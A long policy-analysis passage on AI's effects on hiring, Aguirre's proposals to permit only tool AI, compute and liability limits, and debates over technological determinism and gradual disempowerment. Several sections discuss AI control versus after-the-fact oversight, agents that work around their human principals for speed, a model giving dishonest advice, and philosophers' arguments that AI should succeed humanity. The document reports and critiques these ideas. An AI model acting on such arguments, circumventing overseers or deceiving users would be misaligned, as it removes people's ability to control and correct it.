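Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 regular users is similarly limited because it probably missed people who could not get a first job because of AI. People in computing and mathematical jobs also made up roughly 30% of the sample, compared with 4% of US employment. Respondents who automated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding a new job, and 57% of all respondents said AI had made their skills more valuable. About 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within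 a year, while more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%.

### Support staff with an assistant

Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an earlier, simpler AI assistant that suggested replies, which customer-support staff could use or ignore. With the assistant, staff were about 14% more productive on average, and less experienced staff resolved about 35% more problems per hour, according to the summary in Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* This is augmentation by almost any definition, because a person still dealt with every customer.

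AI helped beginners who already worked in customer support, but it could either increase or reduce hiring. If the number of enquiries stays the same, staff who are 14% more productive need about 12% fewer hours to answer them. A company might then hire fewer people, or it might hire more beginners because they are now nearly as good as experienced staff. The total amount of work would fall unless demand grew, as it did for cloth in the nineteenth century, and people rarely contact customer support more often just because it costs less to run.

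### Young workers on American payrolls

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for effects of AI on hiring in the records of ADP, a payroll company. They followed firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people full-time. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, and divided them into five groups. They then compared employment growth across age groups since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

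Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed occupations rose by about 10%.

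Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of economy-wide job losses. Total employment at the firms they studied grew by about 6%, and even the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. Firms hired fewer young workers, but young workers did not leave or lose exposed jobs more often than other jobs.

The study also used the Economic Index to compare occupations in which people mostly use Claude to automate tasks with those in which they mostly use it for help (augmentation). For workers aged 22 to 25, one standard deviation more automation was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. The link weakened steadily with age. More augmentation was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40, about 2.4 points for those aged 41 to 49, and with no clear loss for young workers. This agrees with the patent evidence that automation and augmentation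 have opposite effects on an occupation. But the comparison follows Anthropic in counting feedback loops as automation, and its labels are based on Claude's users, who may not work at the firms in the payroll data.

### Other explanations for the gap

Critics have suggested other causes. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, which hurt some industries more than others, and technology firms cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Many exposed jobs are easy to do from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap survived when they left out technology firms and computing jobs. The table shows their results after adjusting for other differences between occupations. It compares young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms with records back to 2018. The ranges are approximate and based on the study's standard errors.

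| Adjusted for | Gap, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Education is the alternative explanation that most weakens the case that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so if young graduates were struggling for some unrelated reason, the simple comparison would make it look like an effect of AI. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and what remains is not statistically distinguishable from zero. However, AI may be hurting graduates because it is good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment would remove part of the real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which is evidence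 that education is not the whole explanation.

A general slowdown in hiring would also hurt people looking for a first job more than people who already have one. That would explain much of the difference between young and old without AI, but it explains less well why young people did better in less exposed occupations. More and less exposed occupations had also diverged during the pandemic, but by November 2022 the more exposed ones were roughly back to their earlier position, and have since fallen below it.

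ADP's data over-represent large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Among the 2026 follow-ups that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, Tucker finds a consistent pattern in US government records, with fewer people entering junior jobs. Hyman and colleagues find tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, which would be a different mechanism from reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal. Interest rates and remote work look like weak explanations for the gap. AI probably explains some of it, but nobody can yet say whether AI explains most of the 19% or a small part.

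### Companies that hire less

Employers report something similar. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described anyone losing a job because their position was eliminated. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an AI agent took over the checks.

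These are Anthropic's own customers, and the researchers chose them for variety, so the proportions may not hold for other firms. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the cuts are affecting contractors first, especially those abroad. A count of domestic layoffs would miss both these contractors and the people companies never hired.

Anthropic has also studied its own staff. Entry-level technical jobs fell from nearly 30% of its hiring to 9% between March 2025 and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. If Anthropic's total hiring tripled over that period, it still hired almost as many people into these jobs as before. Researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned Anthropic's motives and the report's framing, since the company was expected to list on the stock market soon and benefits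 if investors believe that agents can do this work.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now build tools to keep track of the agents instead. These employees have kept their jobs and direct far more work than they used to, but they can check only part of it.

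### What workers and programmers asked for

Few studies compare what AI developers intend with what users want. Ranjit and colleagues surveyed 202 American workers and 197 developers about 171 work tasks. They asked the workers what traits an AI system should have when it helps with each task, and the developers what traits they would design into it. Workers wanted systems that were straightforward, tolerant and practical, whereas developers emphasised politeness, strictness and imagination. Both groups wanted AI that adapts to the individual.

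The mismatch is real, but it is weak evidence about replacement because the questions were written on the assumption that AI would help a person do the task. The developers were also engineers recruited through an online survey platform, and probably few of them decide what a leading AI company builds. Workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with personal contact, which bears more directly on what people could lose. Much current AI seems to be aimed at work that people enjoy, unlike Fischer's bomb-disposal robots, which take over work that few people want.

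*AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 860 developers at Microsoft in July 2025. The developers wanted AI to write routine code and tests, set up software environments, monitor systems and keep documentation up to date, but they wanted to keep system design, the final approval of code and the mentoring of new colleagues for themselves. They disagreed about coding itself. One wanted to hand over the code "which I know how to write, but I don't want to write", while another did not want AI to write any, because "that's the part I enjoy".

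About 97% of the developers identified with coding and only 31% with documentation. They were less open to AI help with tasks they identified with, yet they used AI more for those tasks. Many wanted help with chores such as monitoring and setting up environments, but few used AI for them, partly because they did not trust the available tools. The tools evidently did not spread in the order developers would have chosen. One likely reason is that developers can test code automatically. Ranjit and colleagues note that AI tends to spread to tasks whose results someone can check against clear rules.

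If the 400,000 coding sessions are typical, programmers have so far kept more of what they asked for in planning than in writing code. But the survey cannot show that anyone gave them this because they wanted it, since agents may have been worse at planning.

### Whether anyone chose this

People and companies clearly choose how to use AI. In Anthropic's survey, women's share of automated sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's even after adjusting for occupation, so occupation alone does not determine how people use the tool. Anthropic chose to build Claude Code as well as a chat window. A business that connects Claude to its software decides once, for thousands of cases, whether a person will see each answer.

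It is much harder to find anyone who chose the overall result. In Anthropic's survey, over half of respondents hoped for an economy in which people work with AI on things that matter to them, and just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Neither hope involves fewer openings for 23-year-olds. Neely points out that a firm can freeze hiring without announcing it or consulting anyone, and that nobody is there to push back. An applicant who isn't hired cannot tell whether AI was the reason, whereas workers knew when a mill had installed power looms.

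One company Anthropic interviewed decided it could manage without junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query the company's databases themselves. Junior analysts learn which results to question by writing and defending such queries. The company saves on salaries now and can hope to hire experienced analysts later from firms that still train them, but that works only while enough other firms keep training them.

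## Proposals to build only tools, 2024–2026

Each firm decides how much work to hand to AI, but nobody decides the combined result. Anthony Aguirre wants governments to control part of it by banning the most powerful AI systems and making others legally risky to build. He was circulating a first version of his plan by February 2024. The full version, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), gives figures for many of the limits he proposes.

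### What Aguirre would allow

Aguirre draws his line according to how many of three properties a system combines, and his tests for each are fairly easy to meet. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out, or "can easily be made to" carry out, long or complicated tasks in the real world without much supervision. It is strongly general if it does many things that nobody specifically trained it to do. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, though a general system has to match them across a broad range of tasks.

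| Strong in | Examples | What the developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Nothing |
| One property | Self-driving car, AlphaFold, GPT-4 | Depending on the use, a safety case before release |
| Two | MuZero | Registration before training, then a safety case and independent audits |
| All three | None in early 2025 | Approval before training, guaranteed limits on harm, and an off-switch nobody can remove |
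| Any system above the computing limits | None in early 2025 | A ban until countries agree to lift it |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and MuZero learned chess, Go and video games without being given the rules.

GPT-4 counted as weak in autonomy when Aguirre wrote. The agents sold in December 2026 are general, work for hours without supervision and match experts at much programming, so they probably belong in the fourth row of his table. His definition of "full" AGI is far stricter, requiring top expert performance at essentially all cognitive work. A government that adopted his table now would have to demand guarantees for products already on sale, even if nobody considered them AGI.

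### Measuring autonomy

Autonomy is the hardest of the properties to define precisely, because engineers can change it without changing the model. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington propose grading an agent by the role it leaves to its user.

| Level | The user's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs everything and the agent helps on request |
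| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something risky |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch it or switch it off |

The Claude agent that repaired a software pipeline and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix was working at about level 4. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. They suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given setting. Testers could estimate an agent's level by measuring the least human help it needs to reach a set score.

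A regulator could use such a scale to restrict autonomy without restricting intelligence, which is roughly what Aguirre wants. But the levels describe how a product runs, whereas Aguirre asks what someone could easily make it do. An assistant that a customer can turn into a level 5 agent with a short program could be level 2 on Feng's scale and strongly autonomous on Aguirre's. A certificate also can't show whether approvers read what they approve.

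### A forbidden system from permitted parts

Aguirre would allow a company to buy a general model that only answers questions, a narrow program that plans budgets, and an autonomous program that can only send emails and payments, though he would require some paperwork for the general model. If the company then writes a script that passes the model's answers to the other two programs, the combined system has all three properties, although no single program does, and it can run a sales campaign or a fraud without anyone approving a step.

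Aguirre, like Drexler, welcomes composite systems if people can understand how the parts work together and strictly control the whole. He would count the computation of the entire system and hold liable everyone responsible for it. He admits that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

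His rules try to address this by calling a system passive only if it stays passive "even under modest modification". A strict reading of this disqualifies nearly every leading language model, since adding a loop is a modest modification. Chatbots that people now use as tools would then need much the same guarantees as agents. Under a looser reading, a few lines of code could turn a permitted product into a forbidden one. The strict reading is closer to what Aguirre needs, but it makes his category of permitted tools much smaller than it first appears. Developers could enlarge the category by training models that cannot plan far ahead, or that only answer questions, as Bengio's group proposes with Scientist AI.

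### Limits on computation

Aguirre wants to limit computation because nobody knows how to build powerful general AI without a lot of it, and because the hardware comes from very few companies. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips.

Chips can also help enforce the rules. An inspector's computer could send a chip a message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip could also count its operations and stop at a licensed limit until it receives new permission.

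| | Developers report above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations, including training | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| Operations per second when running | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ |

The number of human-speed AIs that the speed limit allows depends heavily on how they work. By Aguirre's estimate, a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) a second to handle text as fast as a person, so a legal system could run at least 10,000 copies at once. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, needed about 10²⁰ operations a second to solve puzzles at human speed, so the same limit would allow only one copy.

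The limit on total operations already looks too high. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Aguirre's ban would begin at more than ten times that amount, so it would have stopped none of them.

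His liability rules have a similar gap. A developer could escape the strictest liability just by showing that a model used less computation than a threshold Aguirre sets at least ten times below the ban's limit. A threshold of 10²⁶ would exempt most of the 2026 Claude models, whatever they can do. His totals for them might be higher than Anthropic's, because he also counts the computation that other models use to prepare training data. But he leaves out trial models that people discard, so the limit would hardly affect the experiments in which researchers find better algorithms.

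Aguirre foresaw some of this. He cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, and warns that if the most capable systems become more efficient as quickly, a fixed limit will not be useful for long. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁷ operations now will take 10²⁶ in two and a half years. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms improve about sixfold a year, which would shorten that time to about fifteen months. An international agency could keep lowering the limit, but it would then have to inspect smaller and cheaper machines with many more owners.

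He describes the limits as a backstop against superintelligence and never relied on them to prevent AGI. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so governments that controlled the chips would have real power over AI companies. To use that power, they would probably have to limit a company's research as well as the size of each model.

### Liability

For AGI, Aguirre would rely first on liability, because legislators can clarify it faster than they can set up a regulator. Under ordinary American rules, a victim usually has to prove that a developer was at fault. Under strict liability, which also applies to people who keep wild animals, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Aguirre would impose strict liability on systems that are highly intelligent, general and autonomous, and each company responsible for such a system could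 be made to pay for all the damage. Developers of weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable systems could go back to the ordinary rules.

Suppose an agent would earn a company $2 billion a year more than a tool would, but has a 5% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. If the company must pay in full, the agent's expected cost is $5 billion a year and the tool is more profitable. But a company worth $30 billion cannot pay more than that, so its expected cost falls to $1.5 billion and the agent becomes more profitable. Liability is therefore weakest as a deterrent against the largest disasters, which are the ones Aguirre fears most. He proposes criminal penalties for grossly negligent executives and court orders to halt dangerous projects, and accepts that large risks will eventually need regulation.

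European lawmakers have struggled to pass a much milder version. The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. By October 2026, after incidents involving AI agents, people were again calling for liability rules. Jahangir (2026) discusses these calls with a member of the European Parliament and a colleague of Aguirre's in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

### Control and proof

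For Aguirre, meaningful human control requires people to be closely involved in what a system does and to make the key decisions. When a system acts alone, its developer must also guarantee limits on what it can do, by giving a number for the chance of failure and a good reason to believe that number.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) complain that people who write about AI often confuse control with oversight. Control has to happen before or while a system acts, whereas oversight can come later. Many users of long-running agents have only oversight. A manager who reads an agent's log every Friday, for example, could not have stopped a payment it made on Tuesday.

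The strongest guarantee would be a mathematical proof. Engineers would state a property exactly, such as "after a stop signal, the program issues no further commands", and prove that it holds for every possible input. They can already do this for short programs, including some that could sit between a model and the outside world. Aguirre hoped that AI would make longer proofs practical, and AI's progress in mathematics since then makes that more likely. But a proof that the stop signal works does not show that anyone will know when to send it. A model could also give dishonest advice without breaking any rule about commands.

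### From an essay to a campaign

Aguirre followed the essay in November 2025 with *Control Inversion*, which argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power from the people who build them. He compares those people to a company boss whose staff all work far faster. In the earlier essay the staff were a hundred times faster, so each could do twenty weeks' work while the boss slept for eight hours. In the newer version, as Clark (2025) retells it in *Import AI 435*, well-meaning staff start to work around the boss just to get things done. Clark, whose company sells agents, found this "quite persuasive".

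The comparison adds a way of losing control that doesn't require a hostile AI, but it assumes that the boss lets the staff proceed. A slow boss could still forbid anyone to sell the company overnight and accept the delay, so the loss of control depends as much on the boss's impatience as on the staff's speed.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) restated the argument as 33 principles that a much wider group could sign. Its supporters include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and the economists Acemoglu and Autor. It extends the idea of replacement to creators, caregivers and companions, and adds protections for children. It gives no figures for computation. It would ban superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely. The technology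 institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, added a statement asking for workers to have a say in how AI is developed and for policies that keep it from displacing them.

One principle is that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". A company that freely chose to delegate every decision would satisfy it, although other principles, such as the one against designs that enfeeble users, weigh against such delegation.

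Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a February survey of 1,004 likely American voters, reports that 80% preferred human control, strong oversight and accountable companies, while 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated development. The first option was chosen by 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters. It also included privacy and protection for children, and respondents did not have to give anything up for it. The result is good evidence that Americans want rules for AI, but little evidence of whether they would accept slower medical research or more expensive services to keep agents off the market. On a separate, more relevant question, 69% agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until it is safe, and 9% disagreed.

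*A Better Path*, published in May 2026, tries to turn the principles into policy. Donline (2026), a computer consultancy that signed the Declaration, lists its main parts:

- liability that rises with autonomy, to give companies a reason to sell controllable tools
- safety checks that rise with capability and risk
- controls on computation to block superintelligence
- a description of tool AI that could compete commercially

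Most of this was in the 2025 essay. The newer parts are the attempt to show that tools can make money and a broader account of what drives replacement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre now describes races for people's attention and emotional attachment as well as for automation and superintelligence. He has also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, made up of more than 50 organisations, which wants to create demand for such tools.

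### What people would give up

Stuart Russell's endorsement on the essay's website, Keep The Future Human, summarizes the essay in three points: building AGI is suicidal, people are doing it for the benefits, and they can get those benefits without AGI. The third point is the easiest to doubt.

Aguirre argues that science already has plenty of human experts and needs better tools for them. One such tool, AlphaFold, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Microsoft's diagnostic system could probably stay legal too, because it can recommend a diagnosis and leave treatment to a doctor. The losses would be larger for systems whose value comes mostly from not needing a person, such as an agent that runs experiments all night. Narrow tools also have limits. Aguirre notes that self-driving cars seem to have one simple task but need a lot of general knowledge to be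 reliable.

He concedes that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but says that almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits of AGI if people built it later. Those who die in the meantime would not, and about 60 million people die each year. On the very generous assumptions that AGI would end all deaths at once and that waiting ten years would make it completely safe, 600 million people would die because of the wait, or 7.5% of the roughly 8 billion alive. Counting only those 8 billion, waiting would save more lives on average than it lost if building AGI now had more than a 7.5% chance of killing everyone. The threshold is much lower with more realistic benefits, and lower again if future generations count. But if ten years of waiting removed only a tenth of the danger, the threshold would be ten times higher, so the case for delay depends on how much researchers could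 reduce the danger in that time.

### What companies say they are building

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most valuable work. On one of its web pages, the Future of Life Institute treats this as the definition of a replacement for people. The definition includes all three of Aguirre's properties, but a system that can outperform workers replaces them only if somebody decides to use it that way.

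In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered an alternative in *Personal Superintelligence*, promising everyone an AI that would help them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with rivals' plans to automate all valuable work centrally. His proposal mainly changes whom the AI serves. A superintelligence that understood its owner and acted for them all day would still be autonomous, general and highly intelligent, so Aguirre would count it among the systems to ban.

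Microsoft's proposal is closer to Aguirre's. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would work on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, within set limits and without much autonomy. He later signed the Declaration, which would prohibit superintelligence for now. The two positions are consistent only if an AI that is superhuman in one field does not count as superintelligence.

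Anthropic's position became the subject of a public dispute in November 2026. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping humans in charge. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Dario Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

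Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car but less clear when companies use the same few models to screen job applicants and approve loans for millions of people. Each decision is a task, but together the decisions determine much of what a government might otherwise regulate.

### The case for succession

Some philosophers and AI researchers would welcome the outcome that Aguirre wants to prevent. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller starts from the claim that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations much better lives if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice. Engineers may one day be able to choose the traits of artificial beings and make them happier and kinder than humans. But the Earth's resources are limited, and those that sustain people could instead sustain artificial beings with better lives. Shiller concludes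 that humanity should plan its own extinction, which could happen without killing anyone if people stopped having children.

Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, relies more on prediction. He said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025 that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He therefore expects succession whatever people want, but thinks they can choose how to regard it, and could see AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them, as parents are of children who surpass them.

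Shiller's argument depends on artificial beings having lives that are good for them. If they felt nothing, humanity would have given up its future for a world in which nobody was happy, and no test can yet rule that out. People would also lose more than he allows, because many want grandchildren and care about what happens after they die. Sutton's comparison with children is comforting only if AI systems keep something that people value, which training does not guarantee.

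Aguirre writes that, after much more research and a global discussion, people may one day decide that "running the world is better left to the machines". The Declaration is less open to succession, and would forbid developers from designing AI systems that deserve to be treated as persons. If developers complied, there would be no artificial beings of the kind Shiller wants to make way for.

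## Competition, and technologies that were refused or redirected, 1970–2026

Limits like Aguirre's last only while the companies and countries that could profit from breaking them comply. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), three founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, think they won't. Their essay, *The future of AI is already written*, calls the decision between AI tools and AI that does entire jobs "a false choice". It argues that somebody will build the latter because it is worth more, so people can only help or wait for others to do it. The essay ends with a recruitment notice, which is a reason to check its argument but not to dismiss it.

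### The case that nobody can choose

Barnett and colleagues compare two ways of cleaning rooms. Someone using a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm has to be in the room and can clean only one room at a time. A manufacturer could instead build a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody present. Barnett and colleagues think nearly every job is like this. They expect people to buy AI tools while AI is too weak to work alone, and then to switch to AI that doesn't need a person. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, and say barriers can delay the stream but not stop it.

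This is a strong form of technological determinism. Part of their evidence is that inventors often reach the same result independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies converge too. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been separated from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they also had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax collectors.

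These examples show that no single inventor can prevent a technology by declining to invent it, but they are little help in predicting which version people will use. Engineers at General Electric and MIT demonstrated two ways to automate the same machine tool within about five years of each other, so there can be a choice of designs even when a technology is bound to be invented.

Their argument about bans is stronger. Countries could turn away from nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job at a similar price. Nothing else could do what nuclear weapons do, and many countries developed them despite efforts to stop their spread. Smugglers took British machine designs abroad in the early nineteenth century even though exporting the machines was illegal, and American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues accept that human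 cloning looks like an exception but point out that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They conclude that people can delay a technology with quick, overwhelming benefits but cannot forgo it.

Even nuclear weapons fit this rule only partly. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and the rest do without them, some under an ally's protection.

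The fact that someone will build a technology does not mean everyone will have to use it. A country could ban cleaning robots built elsewhere and pay more for cleaning, because the work has to be done on site. It would have more trouble protecting its programmers, because their customers can buy software from anywhere.

### Replies to the determinists

*Technocalvinism* (Luke Drago, 2025) compares the Mechanize view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before anyone is born. Drago also has a commercial interest, since his company, Workshop Labs, is developing AI that works for individual users. One of his examples is the wheel, which the Aztecs put on toys but not on carts, although people could have pushed carts without animals. A society can therefore know about a useful technology and not use it. A determinist could answer that the Spanish conquest brought carts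 to Mexico anyway.

Drago also complains that nobody could prove the Mechanize thesis wrong. Barnett and colleagues can say that a technology people gave up had no decisive advantage, and that one they adopted late was only delayed. That is a fair criticism of how they treat history. But they also predict that AI systems that replace workers will outcompete systems that assist them, and this could turn out to be wrong. The spread of agents in programming since they wrote is evidence for this prediction.

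Drago proposes instead to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. He argues that AI arrived early because people chose to speed it up, for instance when donors who expected no return funded OpenAI as a nonprofit. He also thinks researchers have leverage because so few of them can advance the most capable AI. He writes that one turned down a billion dollars from Meta, and the company reportedly had to add another $500 million. But the researcher then accepted, and researchers' leverage shrinks as AI agents do more of the research.

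Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague, objects that the Mechanize argument rests on the assumption that humanity will always coordinate poorly. He expects people to get better at acting on shared intentions, which would let a civilisation choose among technologies. He sees a race between people building technology for coordination and people making human labour worthless. His reply is weakest on timing. States have learned to cooperate on some problems, but this has usually taken decades, and AI may advance too quickly for that.

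Another reply, *water above the ocean*, was posted on the forum LessWrong by a self-described technological determinist. He argues that the route can matter enormously even if the destination is fixed, and points out that water can stay frozen in a glacier for a million years on its way to the sea. Canada, India and the United States all left British rule, which he thinks was bound to happen, but Canada left slowly and peacefully while India's independence displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. He also considers the harm caused by delay, such as deaths in road accidents that self-driving cars would have prevented.

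Believing that AI is inevitable can speed up its development. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the belief that AI will transform society creates pressure to build it first. A company that expects its rivals to build agents has a reason to build its own.

### How well-behaved tools could displace people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their civilisation to AI systems that each did what their users asked, even if countries coordinated and nobody built an AI with goals of its own.

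Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do mainly because they cannot run without them. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but the authors think this matters less. Consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy, and workers receive about 60% of its income. Businesses have to please people because they need them as customers and staff. If AI replaces people in these roles, businesses will have less reason to please them.

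A firm that has managers approve every investment will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, and may lose business until it does the same. Once people expect AI to take over a skill, they have less reason to spend years learning it, which makes the takeover more likely. People might still live well on dividends or state benefits while making fewer and fewer of the economy's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

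**Culture.** Ideas have needed people to hold and spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. An idea that AI systems could write, spread and refine among themselves could survive even if it ruined the people who believed it. People may also prefer AI companions for their endless patience.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. AI could do much of this work. Politicians might also ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Even if the answers were good and politicians still voted on every bill, they would be making few of the real decisions.

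The three also interact. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but citizens would then be in Brynjolfsson's trap, living on payments they had little power to protect. Companies that grow rich from AI can also spend some of the money lobbying against rules that would slow them down.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks building tools is enough, because every system in the story could be a tool. Aguirre's limits would not stop a minister from accepting a tool's advice every time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a mathematical model of this idea, in which a person loses control to a system that only gives advice.

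Following advice is not always a loss, though. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, distinguishes deference from disempowerment. Deference becomes disempowering if, for example, it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not really their own. A patient who accepts a correct diagnosis has lost nothing important. Counting how often people follow AI would therefore exaggerate disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody yet has good measures of it, and suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

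Their argument also depends on how strong competition is, which varies a great deal. A company in a crowded market may have to remove slow human approvals, but a court can keep human judges without risking bankruptcy. AT&T kept its telephone operators for decades partly because it had few local rivals. Countries compete too, but a rich country can tolerate some inefficiency for a long time.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Chip factories need reliable electricity, trade and law. If AI badly damaged the institutions that provide these, it might also stop its own progress, in which case people would regain some control, but only through a collapse.

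Some of the disagreement is about values. Barnett objects to AI taking power by force but has written that a peaceful transfer through lawful trade and voluntary agreements would probably be good or at least neutral. Kulveit and colleagues would call a permanent loss of human influence a catastrophe even if nobody broke a law.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the point about governments in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, which compares AI to oil. Many countries with valuable natural resources have grown more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A government that lives on oil gains much less from having healthy, educated workers than one that lives on taxing them, and may spend only what it takes to get the oil to port. Drago and Laine expect governments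 and companies that earn their money from AI to similarly lose their reasons to invest in people.

They show how this would work by answering a common objection, that teaching jobs seem safe because parents may always want human teachers. Governments fund schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Without that return, there might be nobody to pay for teachers, even if parents wanted them as much as ever.

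Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies came to play a role similar to oil's in those countries, the curse would have begun.

But Drago and Laine's own evidence shows that incentives do not determine the outcome. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that such differences arise because rulers who feel threatened by their people spend more on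 them.

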